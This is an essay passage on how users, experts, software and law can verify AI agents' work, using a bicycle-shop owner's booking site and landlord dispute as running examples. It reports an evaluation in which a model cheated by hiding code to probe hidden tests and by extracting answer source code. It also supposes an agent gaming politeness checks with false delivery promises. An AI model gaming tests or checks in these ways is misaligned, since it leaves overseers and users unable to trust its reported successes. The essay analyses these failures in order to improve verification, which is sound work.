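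The rule assumes that the user could do the task and would recognise bad work. Suppose the shop owner would need 300 hours to learn to build a safe booking site. If the agent succeeds one time in ten and she spends five hours on the attempt, the formula still gives an average saving of 25 hours. But that saving depends on her recognising the nine failures in ten, and she would probably put most of them online. Mollick writes that expertise in the subject improves every part of the calculation.

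Engineers and researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, reported similar habits in a survey of 132 staff and interviews with 53 of them (Anthropic, 2025). They said they tend to delegate work that is easy to verify, self-contained, boring or unimportant, such as a script they will soon throw away, and to keep high-level design decisions for themselves. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20 percent of their work.

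Some of them also delegate simple jobs in areas they know little about, which doesn't fit the rule. One person who didn't know the infrastructure tools well left most infrastructure problems to Claude because they weren't difficult. But it takes some knowledge to judge that a problem is easy, and the shop owner would probably have called her database simple. A security engineer recalled a clever proposal from Claude that only someone with experience would have recognised as dangerous.

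The survey was not anonymous and concerned the employer's own product. It also recorded what people delegate, not whether their choices prevented errors.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it, because training depends on scoring a huge number of attempts. Training works best when everyone agrees on what a good answer is, and when checks are fast, can be run on many answers at once, track quality closely and can rank the answers. If Wei is right, people who delegate only easily checked work will also tend to choose work that agents do well. He supports the law with examples but does not apply it to what a particular user should delegate.

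### Splitting a dispute into pieces

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a stricter rule called contract-first decomposition. The user, or software acting for her, delegates a task only if there is a precise way to verify the outcome. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, she splits the task into smaller ones until each matches an available check, such as an automated test or a formal proof. The user and the agent agree on the check before the work starts, and an agent that can't supply the required evidence has to decline the job.

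The proposal is mainly about AI agents that delegate to other agents, but it covers human users too. The shop owner could apply it to her dispute with her landlord over the burst pipe. "Get me compensation for the ruined stock" has no precise check, so she would split the task up.

| Piece of work | Possible check | Can she do it? |
|---|---|---|
| List the ruined stock and its value | Compare the list with invoices and photographs | Yes |
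| Put the emails to the landlord in order | Compare them with her mailbox | Yes |
| Quote the repair clause in the lease | Search the lease for the exact words | Yes |
| Cite earlier cases | Look up each case and read it | Partly |
| Work out the deadline for suing | Add the time limit to the date of the leak | Only if she knows which limit applies |
| Choose the legal claim | Ask a lawyer | No |
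| Decide whether to accept an offer | Ask a lawyer to estimate her chances | No |

The procedure doesn't work for the deadline. She knows when the pipe burst and can count forward on a calendar, but the time limit depends on whether the court treats her claim as a broken contract or as damaged property. She could split this question again into what the lease promises and what caused the loss, but each piece would still be a legal question whose answer she can't check.

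An offer to settle raises the same difficulty. Suppose the landlord offers $2,500. Going to court would cost her $1,000 whether or not she wins, and winning would bring in $6,000. With a 50 percent chance of winning, going to court is worth $2,000 on average, and she should accept the offer. With a 70 percent chance, it is worth $3,200, and she should refuse. She can check this arithmetic but not the probability of winning, on which the decision depends.

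For such cases, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the user can give some pieces to a human and, if she lacks the expertise to verify a result, turn to a third party, such as a certified expert, a panel or a specialised auditing agent. The shop owner would still pay a lawyer, but perhaps for half an hour on the claim and the offer instead of a review of everything. This is a real saving if her list of pieces is complete. If the lease required her to give written notice before suing and nobody listed this, nobody would check whether she had done so.

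Tomašev and colleagues would exempt short, unimportant and predictable tasks from the procedure, because arranging a check could take more effort than the task is worth. They also warn that people who receive too many requests to verify small steps may start approving them without thinking. Splitting the work into smaller steps could therefore make people check each one less carefully.

Their payment scheme also works poorly for faults that the user can't see. A neutral contract would hold the agent's payment, and the work would count as successful unless the user challenged it within a set period. The shop owner would challenge a site that crashed, but a missing access rule could easily go unnoticed until the period ended. An error found later would still lower the agent's reputation score, but that would not compensate the shop owner. Tomašev and colleagues argue for their framework and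 map it onto existing software standards, but they report no experiment with it.

### Four zones of work

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a theoretical paper by the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, sorts tasks into four zones by whether they are cheap to automate and whether they are affordable to verify. A task is cheap to automate if an AI can do it for less than a person's wage. It is affordable to verify if the check costs less than the verification budget, the most anyone would pay for it.

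| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

In the bicycle shop, adding up the value of the ruined stock belongs in the Safe Industrial Zone. Straightening a bent wheel is in the Human Artisan Zone, since an agent can't do it but the owner can see at once whether the wheel is straight. Deciding whether to open a second shop may be in the Pure Tacit Zone. The booking site is in the Runaway Risk Zone if checking it costs more than the owner would pay.

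In the paper's model, the cost of verifying a task is

c_H = w × t/S,

where w is the checker's wage, t is how long it takes for the truth about the result to come out, and S is the checker's experience. A compiler, the program that translates code for the computer, exposes some mistakes within milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to show. An experienced checker can often anticipate the outcome instead of waiting for it.

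In an invented example, t is two hours. The shop owner values her time at $40 an hour and has an S of only 0.1, so checking the site herself would cost her $800. An engineer who charges $150 an hour and has an S of 2 can do it for $150. A specialist with an S of 2.5 works faster but charges $400 an hour, so the check costs $320. If the budget is $300, only the engineer is affordable. The cost of checking therefore depends on the checker as well as the task. The paper warns that experts' wages can rise faster than their efficiency, in which case a faster check costs more.

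The zone also depends on whose losses count when setting the budget. In the earlier example of the booking site, the engineer's check costs $300. It saves the owner $90 on average, but it saves her and her customers $2,790 together. The site therefore belongs in the Runaway Risk Zone if only her losses count, but moves to the Safe Industrial Zone if everyone's do.

The paper calls the harm from such unverified work a "Trojan Horse" externality. An externality is a cost that falls on people outside the decision, and this one goes unnoticed at first because the work uses real resources and looks valuable.

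### The widening gap

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that this problem will grow. More computing power and recorded knowledge make automation cheaper, while verification still depends on human time and experience. When experts correct an agent's mistakes, their corrections become training data, which speeds up automation. Agents also take over the routine work through which beginners used to become experts. The paper cites a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This fits the argument but doesn't show that experienced checkers are already becoming scarce.

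The paper measures the problem by the "measurability gap", the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can affordably verify. There can still be a lot of risk when the gap is zero. Suppose 40 percent of tasks are in the Safe Industrial Zone and 20 percent are in each of the other three zones. Agents can then cheaply do 60 percent of all tasks, and people can affordably verify 60 percent, so the gap is zero. But a third of the tasks that agents can do cheaply are too expensive to verify.

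In the model, agent work also counts as productive only if people can afford to verify it. This is too strict for work that is usually right and does little harm when it is wrong. The shop owner's demand letter was worth $1,500 to her on average without any check. If people across a country sent such letters, none of that work would count as productive in the model, even though most of the senders would be better off.

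The gap also doesn't have to widen if checking becomes cheaper too. The paper proposes tools that condense an agent's behavior into something an expert can quickly assess, and simulated practice to replace the lost routine work. Its theory shows how the two costs could diverge, but measurements are needed to show how fast they are diverging.

Catalini wants to build verification into the way companies use agents, so that automation grows only as fast as people can trust it. He expects attempts to limit AI to assisting people to fail under competitive pressure, as Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher, also wants to expand checking. His rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker", and he argues that if AI writes scientific papers automatically, automated checks should examine them.

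### When the parts are right and the whole is wrong

One objection to splitting work into checkable pieces is that each piece can pass its checks and the combined result can still be wrong. Suppose one agent builds a shop's booking form and another builds its calendar. Each meets its specification and passes its tests, but the specifications assume different time zones. The form sends nine o'clock in local time, the calendar reads it as universal time, and the booking appears at four in the morning.

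Splitting a task into more parts creates more places where this can happen. Ten parts form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. In a real project, the parts in most pairs are unrelated, but someone has to know which pairs are related.

One remedy for software is to test the whole as well as the parts. A single trial booking would expose the error with the time. Tomašev and colleagues also recommend choosing parts that depend little on one another, and they hold the agent that assembles the result responsible for all of it, including other agents' work. The user can then hold that agent to account, but she still has to notice that something is wrong.

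A legal letter has no equivalent of the trial booking. Suppose the shop owner's letter correctly quotes the landlord's duty to repair the pipes and correctly states that she reported the leak in January. Both statements are easy to check, but the letter helps the landlord because it shows she knew about the leak, and another clause in the lease requires tenants to move their goods away from a known leak. To find this problem, a lawyer has to read the whole letter against the whole lease, which is the expensive review that splitting was supposed to avoid.

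### Knowing what to ask for

Writing a precise specification also takes expertise the user lacks. To put "customers can read only their own bookings" in the contract, the shop owner would have to know that customers might otherwise be able to read each other's. Tests derived from an incomplete specification will be incomplete too.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers some evidence that the user's knowledge of the task matters. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude rated how much each user seemed to know about the task, judging partly by how precise their instructions were. A session counted as a "verified success" if it appeared to achieve its purpose and left evidence of this, such as passing tests. Users rated as novices reached verified success in 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent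 for those rated intermediate or higher.

When a session ran into trouble, novices failed without producing any code 19 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. The comparison is between sessions with similar kinds of work, task values and users, but people who know more may still differ from novices in other ways.

Knowing the subject mattered more than being a programmer. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34 percent of the time and others 29 percent. An accountant who can state exactly which rules a program must enforce counts as an expert even if she has never written code. By this standard, the shop owner is an expert on repair schedules and a novice on database security, although her booking site requires knowledge of both.

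The difference in verified success may partly reflect how Anthropic measured it. One sign of expertise was what users asked Claude to verify, and people who ask for tests are more likely to end up with passing tests as evidence of success. A novice could get equally good work with less evidence. But novices also reached at least partial success less often, 77 percent of the time compared with 91 to 92 percent, and this measure does not require such evidence. Neither measure covers what happened after the session, so if an agent built the shop's insecure site, the session might still count as a success because the owner was pleased with it.

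An agent can fill some of the gaps by asking questions. A reader commenting on Mollick's post points out that Claude Code can interview the user with multiple-choice questions until the instructions are complete. This would probably reveal that the shop has only one repair stand. It helps less if the agent asks who should have access to which tables and the owner picks an answer at random.

Somebody else can also write the specification in advance. Many professions already have standard documents for handing over work, such as film directors' shot lists and software requirements. Mollick finds that these work remarkably well as instructions for AI. Checks can be prepared in advance too. Wei points out that once someone has written an answer key or a set of tests, every later answer is easy to check. One engineer could write a standard specification for booking sites, including a test that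 requests customer data without logging in, and thousands of shops could use it. It would cover what most booking sites have in common, but not a feature that only one shop wants.

### What the checks leave out

If people reward whatever passes a check, agents may get better at passing it without getting better at the job. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls this an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose the shop owner has an agent answer her customers' emails and checks only whether the replies are fast and polite. The agent could pass both checks by promising everyone that their bicycle will be ready on Friday, whether or not that is true.

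She could add a check on whether the bicycles were ready as promised, but then the agent might promise every repair for the end of next month. Each new check closes one loophole, but it's still hard to measure what she cares about, which is whether customers can rely on the shop. The paper suggests designing agents to fall back on cautious behavior when nobody can supervise them properly. An agent that didn't know when a repair would be finished would then have to ask her instead of naming a date.

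Easily checked tasks could also crowd out more important ones. The Anthropic survey offers mixed evidence. Staff estimated that 27 percent of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done without it. This included "nice-to-have" work such as interactive dashboards, but also testing, documentation and exploratory research. Since the same people mostly kept design decisions for themselves, delegating the easily checked work may have left them more time for the hard questions. The survey did not record how they used the time they saved, so this can't be confirmed.

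### People with no alternative

A limit on delegation can depend on the task or on the user, but one based only on the task ignores who does the checking. Wei lists a website like Instagram among the things any layperson can quickly verify, but a layperson can verify only that the site appears to work. If a company or regulator relied on this to list websites as safe to delegate, the shop owner could publish her site with its open database. A ban on AI-drafted court filings would also stop a lawyer who could check the draft in an hour.

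A limit based on the user avoids both mistakes but excludes many of the people who need an agent most, because they have no other help. It would let the lawyer use an agent for court filings but forbid the shop owner to. The shop owner gains more from the agent than the lawyer does if her alternative is to drop the claim. Many people who can't afford a lawyer are in her position.

If such a rule forced the shop owner to pay the lawyer $300 to check the demand letter, she would be $210 worse off on average. If she didn't have the $300, she would lose the $1,500 that the unchecked letter was worth to her. A lawyer with a similar claim would lose only the time it takes him to read the letter.

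Tomašev and colleagues also warn that safety could become a "luxury good", with poorer users left to rely on unverified work. They would guarantee every user a minimum level of reliability and make some checks compulsory, for example for financial transactions and health data. But a compulsory check that users have to pay for can exclude poorer users as effectively as a ban on delegating.

Compulsory checks are easier to justify when other people bear the loss. If the demand letter is wrong, the shop owner mostly harms herself, and she can reasonably decide to take that risk. The unchecked booking site exposes her customers to an average loss of $3,000, and they have no say in it. A shop that can't afford to make such a site safe can reasonably be expected to take bookings by phone.

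The strongest reply to the objection about exclusion is to make checking cheaper, so that fewer people have to choose between an unchecked result and none. The engineer's check of the booking site and the lawyer's check of the letter each cost the owner $300 and save her $90 on average. If standard tests or shared reviews lowered the price of each check to $80, she would gain from buying both, so nobody would have to force her. Her customers' average loss would then fall from $3,000 to $300.

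*Some Simple Economics of AGI* recommends that governments treat the means of verification as a public good and fund their development, much as they might fund basic research. It also recommends making companies liable for more of the damage their agents cause, which would make them willing to spend more on checking.

Some work may stay expensive to check for a long time. A standard test can show whether a database is open, but not whether the shop owner should accept the landlord's $2,500. She can pay a lawyer, follow the agent's advice or rely on her own judgment. If a rule barred her from asking the agent and she couldn't afford a lawyer, she would have to guess.

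## What can replace the user's own check?

When a user can't check an agent's work, software can test it, a second AI can review it, or a professional can look at the parts that matter most. Each of these can catch an error before it does harm. Liability and insurance don't detect errors by themselves, but they can shift the loss to someone better able to prevent it.

### Tests and proofs

An automated test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For the booking site, a test could create two customers, log in as one and request the other's bookings. If the site returns them, the test fails. Once written, the test takes almost no effort to run and can run again after every change, but it catches only the faults that its author thought of.

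An agent can write the tests too, but it will build its own misunderstandings into them. The shop owner never mentioned that she has only one repair stand, so the agent may write a test to confirm that three customers can book the same nine o'clock slot. The site would pass that test, and a report that all 40 tests passed would show only that the site does what the agent thought she wanted.

A formal proof is a mathematical argument, which software can check step by step, that a program meets its specification for every possible input. It can show that no customer can ever read another's bookings, whereas a test can show this only for the cases it tries. But writing the specification in a formal language takes a specialist, and the proof doesn't cover anything the specification leaves out. If the specification covers the booking page but not the nightly backup, the backup file could be open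 to anyone and the proof would still be correct. The shop owner couldn't read the formal specification, so she would need a plain English version and would have to trust whoever translated it.

The company that hosts the sites is in a better position to arrange all this. Suppose it spends $30,000 on security tests and runs them on 10,000 shops' sites before publishing the sites. That comes to $3 per site, and the owners don't need to know the tests exist.

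### Passing a test without doing the task

Agents sometimes pass a test without doing the work. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR counted exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy as cheating. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

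The estimate depended mostly on what METR did with these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It detected cheating more often with this model than with any other public model it had evaluated in the same setup, though it notes that the wording of the instructions can affect the rate. The results don't show how often agents cheat on ordinary jobs, which may not have hidden tests to exploit. But a user who receives only a list of passed tests treats every pass as a success, as in the last row.

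Whoever runs the tests can make cheating harder by keeping them where the agent can't read or change them, and by running them on a separate copy of the work once the agent has finished. Someone also has to check how the agent passed. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) call an agent's autonomy verifiable only if evidence outside the model's own account can confirm that it succeeded, followed the rules and caused no important side effects. They point out that a narrow coding agent with tests and a record of every change may be easier to verify than a stronger agent that clicks through a website.

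### A second AI as reviewer

A user can set up an AI review herself in a few minutes, often at no extra cost. In software, such reviews already find real flaws, as in the audit by Deng and colleagues, but they also raise many false alarms.

A second model is less useful as a check if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

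Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. Kim and colleagues also had models grade one another. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves by accepting wrong answers they would have given too, and underrated more accurate models by rejecting correct answers they would not have given. An older or cheaper reviewer could therefore lead the shop owner to change work that was already correct.

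A reviewer catches fewer of the agent's errors if it tends to make the same ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that each answers 20 percent of legal questions wrongly, each question has three wrong answers, and the reviewer objects whenever its own answer differs from the agent's. If their errors are independent, the reviewer misses about 7 percent of the agent's errors, because it must also be wrong (20 percent) and happen to pick the same wrong answer (a third of the time). But if the questions the agent gets wrong are also hard for the reviewer, it might get half of them wrong and pick the agent's answer in 60 percent of those cases. It would then miss 30 percent of the agent's errors.

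Real drafts can be wrong in more ways than answers to multiple-choice questions, so two models may make the same error less often. But if the drafting and reviewing models are both wrong about a time limit, the reviewer will still approve a complaint that relies on it.

Asking many models doesn't necessarily replace the user's own check, because the models can make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about law. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. If 15 models were each right 75 percent of the time and made independent errors, the majority would be right on about 98 percent of questions.

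Disagreement between the models may be more useful than their vote. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, so at least one was right in about nine out of ten cases where the majority was wrong. The shop owner can't tell which model to believe, but she can ask a lawyer when the models disagree. She might pay for many unnecessary consultations, though, because some models will also disagree when the majority is right.

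Using several agents in different roles has similar limits. Zhu and Cai find that it allows specialisation but adds cost and correlated failures. They also cite comparisons suggesting that some of the reported gains came from more computing power rather than the division of labour.

### Invented criticism

A model asked to find weaknesses may invent them. Guttenbeil (2026), in *Hallucinated scepticism*, writes that when he asks AI to tear apart his strongest legal documents, it "manufactures" weak points almost every time instead of finding them. He calls this a hazard for people who aren't experts.

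This is one lawyer's experience, and he may overrate his own documents. He also chose strong ones, which presumably have fewer real weaknesses. But the problem he describes would make AI criticism hard for an outsider to use. Suppose that 20 percent of drafts have a serious flaw, and that the reviewer reports a serious flaw in 90 percent of those drafts and in 60 percent of the sound ones. Then only 27 percent of the drafts it flags have a serious flaw. If the shop owner rewrites her letter after every such report, she will mostly be rewriting sound letters.

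She can make the review more useful by asking for a demonstration she can judge. For example, she could add an invented customer to her booking site, then ask a second agent, which has no password or access to her files, to get the customer list. If the agent returns the invented customer's name and phone number, the database is exposed, and she doesn't need to understand how the agent got in. She can then have the fault repaired and repeat the test. If the agent finds nothing, the site could still be unsafe, because a better attacker might succeed. Similarly, an AI that claims a cited case doesn't support her argument can show her the passage where the court rejected that argument.

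Many legal and financial judgments, such as whether to accept a settlement offer, allow no such demonstration.

### An hour of an expert's time

A professional can help by reviewing the agent's work without doing the whole job. The lawyer whose fees Brownfield had to pay in part charged about $250 an hour, and Haynes assumed $100 an hour for a code reviewer. In GDPval, experts needed about an hour to check an AI's version of a typical task. At those rates, reviewing one piece of work might cost $100 to $250. It would cost more if the work were complicated or the expert insisted on reading the whole file first.

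The shop owner can also buy less than a full review. In the earlier example, a lawyer's full check of her court filing cost $300 and raised the filing's average value from −$200 to $1,300. Suppose she instead pays $150 for half an hour and asks which legal claim to make and when the deadline is. If mistakes about these account for 60 percent of her expected loss of $2,000, and the lawyer catches 95 percent of them, the conversation reduces her expected loss by $1,140. The filing is then worth $790 to her, after the lawyer's fee. The full check is still better, but the half hour is enough to make the filing worth submitting.

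She needs some knowledge to pick the right two questions. She may be safer asking the lawyer, in the first five minutes, what usually goes wrong in such cases and letting him choose what to look at. He would probably also ask when she first knew about the leaking pipe, which nobody could learn from the draft.

Experts also miss errors, as most did in the experiment by Ma and colleagues. An independent reviewer with more time might do better, but a hurried professional who sees a tidy document may not check it much more carefully than the user did.

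Experts could help many users at once by inspecting a random sample of an agent's work. Suppose engineers examine 200 of the 100,000 booking sites that an agent has built, and find serious faults in ten. The agent's rate of seriously faulty sites is then probably between 2 and 9 percent. At $300 per inspection, the sample costs $60,000, or 60 cents per site built. It gives the shop owner a reasonable estimate of the agent's reliability, which she couldn't get from her own experience, though it doesn't tell her whether her own site is faulty.

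Someone independent of the provider should choose the sample and publish the result, because the provider benefits from a low number. Even outside evaluators may depend on the provider. METR, for example, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR writes that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

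### An experiment with sellers who could cheat

Clients of professionals rely on liability and reputation as well as checks. In a laboratory experiment with 936 students, Dulleck and colleagues tested how well such protections work. Half of the students played customers and half played sellers over 16 rounds.

Each customer had a problem that was equally likely to be minor or serious, and only the seller learned which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and solved only minor problems, while an expensive one cost 6 points and solved either kind. Solving the problem was worth 10 points to the customer. Sellers set a price for each treatment, and customers then decided whether to buy. If a customer didn't buy, the customer and the seller each received 1.6 points.

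Without further rules, sellers had a strong reason to cheat. A seller who charged 8 points for the expensive treatment earned 2 points by providing it and 6 by secretly providing the cheap one. A cheated customer with a serious problem lost the 8 points he had paid.

The researchers varied four conditions:

- Liability required sellers to provide a treatment that solved the problem.
- Verifiability required them to charge for the treatment they actually provided, though the customer still didn't know whether he had needed it.
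- Reputation let customers recognise sellers they had dealt with before.
- Competition let them choose among four sellers.

The table shows the results without reputation or competition. Undertreatment means giving the cheap treatment to someone with a serious problem, and efficiency is the share of the possible gains that the participants achieved.

| Rules | Customers who bought | Efficiency | Undertreatment |
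|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | About 50% | Below 20% | 53% |
| Verifiability only | About 50% | Below 20% | 60% |
| Liability only | Above 80% | Above 80% | Impossible |
| Both | Above 80% | Above 80% | Impossible |

In theory, verifiability should have worked as well as liability. A seller who charges 6 points for the cheap treatment and 10 for the expensive one earns 4 points either way, so he has no reason to cheat. But few sellers chose such prices. Most made the cheap treatment more profitable, and many then gave it to customers who needed the expensive one. With a detailed list of what the agent built, the shop owner would be in a similar position to these customers, because she would know what she got but not whether it was enough.

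Reputation had little effect on efficiency. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it didn't make the market more efficient, because sellers still often provided too little treatment. This weakens the case for relying on customer ratings to sort good agents from bad ones. Customers in the experiment could tell from their points after each round whether the treatment had worked. The shop owner may never find out that her site leaks, so her rating would be even less informative.

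The experiment is less conclusive about liability for agents. Its rules made it impossible for sellers to provide too little, whereas a real customer has to notice the damage, prove who caused it and perhaps go to court. Every seller also knew what the customer needed and could provide it, so liability only had to stop deliberate cheating. Agents also make honest mistakes, and their providers can't prevent all of them at a reasonable cost.

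A provider also has less reason to check its work when faults go unnoticed. In the earlier example, the booking site had a 10 percent chance of a leak that would cost the owner and her customers $31,000, or $3,100 on average. If the provider had to pay for all of it, it would spend $300 on an engineer who catches 90 percent of faults. But if the victims trace only one leak in ten back to the site, the provider expects to pay only $310, and the engineer would save it $279, which is less than the engineer costs. The $3 test would still be worth running if it caught even a small share of the faults.

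### Warranties and insurance

A provider can promise to pay even where the law doesn't require it. A warranty that refunds the shop owner if the site stops working mostly covers faults she would notice anyway. She would get more protection from a provider that promised a fixed payment to anyone who could read her customers' data without permission. That would give security researchers a reason to look for such flaws and the provider a reason to find them first.

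An insurer can reward customers who arrange a check by charging them less, although insurance doesn't prevent errors directly. Suppose the insurer charges the average expected loss plus 30 percent for its own costs. Without a check, a policy covering both the shop owner's and her customers' losses from a leak would cost $4,030. Only 1 percent of such sites remain faulty after the engineer checks them, so with a check the premium would fall to $403. The shop owner would therefore be willing to pay him $300 for the check.

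If the policy covered only her own loss of $1,000, the premium would be $130 without the check and $13 with it. The difference is too small to pay for the engineer. Insurance therefore protects her customers only if the policy covers their losses, and she may have little reason to buy such a policy unless a law or the hosting company requires it.

The insurer also has to estimate how often agents make mistakes, which it could do with random inspections like those described above. A harder problem is that many customers may suffer the same loss at once, which rarely happens with workshop fires. One agent could leave out the same access rule on 10,000 sites, and an attacker could find them all with a script. Spreading its policies across customers of several AI companies would protect the insurer less than usual if the companies' models tend to make the same errors. The insurer might limit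 its total payout or exclude mistakes by AI, so the shop owner would need to know whether her policy covers an agent's errors.

### Nippon Life's lawsuit against OpenAI

Courts have not settled how far existing law makes AI providers responsible for professional work. Licensing laws exist partly because clients can't judge the people who advise them. In 1841, the Illinois Supreme Court refused a legal brief signed by an unlicensed agent and described the licensing rule as protection against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders" (Kalish, 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*). An insurer now wants a federal court in Illinois to apply the same licensing law to OpenAI.

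According to the insurer, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024. When she asked her lawyer a year later about reopening the case, he reminded her that she had signed away that right. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit". ChatGPT agreed that she had, so she dismissed her lawyers and used it to write a motion to reopen the case. The insurer's complaint against OpenAI, quoted in the ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, counts 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements in that case. After the court denied her motion, she filed a new lawsuit, again with ChatGPT's help.

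If the allegations are true, Dela Torre already had an expert's answer, and an AI review made things worse by persuading her to reject it.

Nippon accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, interfering with the settlement and helping Dela Torre abuse the courts. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. In May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026). OpenAI also argued that a program that predicts words can't have the knowledge or intent some of the claims require. Nippon replied that OpenAI is responsible for its product and that the relevant intent is the company's. Nippon later cited OpenAI's report on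 a hacking incident, in which the company described its agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal.

The case was still pending on October 9, 2026. Even a ruling for OpenAI might not protect it from similar claims, because another Illinois law, from 1917, bars corporations from providing legal services. Kalish considers that law the more obvious fit, but Nippon didn't rely on it.

If Nippon wins, the money will go to Nippon, Dela Torre's opponent, and not to her. A win could still give OpenAI a reason to prevent bad filings, and it would cover costs that opponents now often bear themselves. A user who loses a good claim because of a bad draft would need a different lawsuit.

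### New York's bill on professional advice

A New York bill originally offered users a more direct remedy. It would have barred chatbots from giving any "substantive" response that only a licensed professional may give, and let users sue for actual damages. Companies could not have avoided this liability by notifying users that they were talking to a machine (Yolin (2026), *New York Bill Would Create Liability For Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*). The bill's sponsor argued that a person who poses as a doctor and gives harmful advice is liable, and that the same standard should apply to chatbots (Gonzalez (2026), *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*).

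Senators narrowed the bill on May 26, 2026. The new version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), prohibits companies from knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional. It no longer lets users sue, but the state's attorney general could seek up to $15,000 per day. A disclaimer still doesn't protect a company, but the company isn't liable if the user deliberately bypassed its safeguards.

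The amended bill keeps little of the original protection for the shop owner. The state could act against the company that runs an agent if the agent introduced itself as her attorney, but the bill would probably not apply if the agent said that it was an AI and then used the wrong time limit. She would not get a right to compensation under the bill in either case. The bill covers law, medicine and engineering, among other professions, but not accountancy, so it wouldn't help with her tax return.

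The Senate sent the bill to its Rules Committee on June 5, and LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) listed no final vote as of early September. On October 28, New York's governor signed a different chatbot law, which protects companion chatbot users under 18, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). Also in October, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

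Consumer protection law can also stop a company from making unfounded promises. In January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission reached an agreement with DoNotPay that restricted what the company could claim about its AI service, according to Dechert's *Artificial Advice, Real Liability* (2026). Such rules help a user choose a service, but she can't use them to check whether a particular draft is right.

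### The case against provider liability

Critics of the original New York bill feared that it would take help away from people who couldn't get it elsewhere. A tenant who asks a chatbot to explain an eviction letter needs a substantive answer about the law, and the bill would have made it risky to give one. Reason's *This Bill in New York State Would Protect Lawyers From AI Competition* (2026) quotes Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, who says nobody would demand that libraries remove law books because readers might misuse them. *NY Chatbot Bill Drawing Tech Resistance* (Clark, 2026) reports a warning from the Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, that the bill would stop chatbots from giving basic information and invite frivolous lawsuits.

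The Business Council of New York State's *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* (2026) objected that the bill could make a company liable even if its chatbot clearly said it was an AI and never claimed to be a lawyer. The council also feared the wording could prevent doctors and lawyers from using AI in their own work, and wanted the bill to target impersonation instead. The amendment a month later made that change.

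These groups speak for businesses or generally oppose regulation, but their main argument has some merit. In principle, liability needn't reduce what a user gains. The shop owner's demand letter had a 20 percent chance of a $500 mistake, for an average loss of $100. If the provider had to compensate her for mistakes, it could charge $100 more per letter, and she would be equally well off on average. For the unchecked court filing, the average loss was $2,000, more than the $1,800 she could expect to gain. A provider that had to cover this loss would rightly stop offering unchecked filings.

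The provider of a general chatbot charges a flat monthly fee, so it can't set a price for each letter. It would also have to pay lawyers to defend it against lawsuits from people who would have lost their cases anyway. Above all, it would bear the losses from bad answers but receive hardly any of the benefit from good ones. Explaining the eviction letter might save the tenant's home while earning the company a few cents. If one wrong answer could cost it thousands of dollars, the cheapest policy is to refuse all such questions. That would hurt the tenant more than people who can afford a lawyer, because she might have no other source of advice.

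In the laboratory experiment, by contrast, more customers bought when sellers were liable. But those sellers could always solve the customer's problem at a known cost, so they had no reason to leave the market. Whether AI companies would improve their checks or withdraw their services probably depends on how expensive it is to prevent the errors they would have to pay for.

A narrower rule could hold a provider liable only if it skipped a check that costs less than the harm the check would be expected to prevent. A company that published the shop's site without running a $3 test for open databases would have to pay for the leak. A company that had tested its chatbot carefully would not have to pay if the chatbot got a detail of the eviction letter wrong. The tenant could still get an explanation, but she would bear the harm from any remaining mistakes. Judges would also need experts to tell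 them which checks a careful company would have run.
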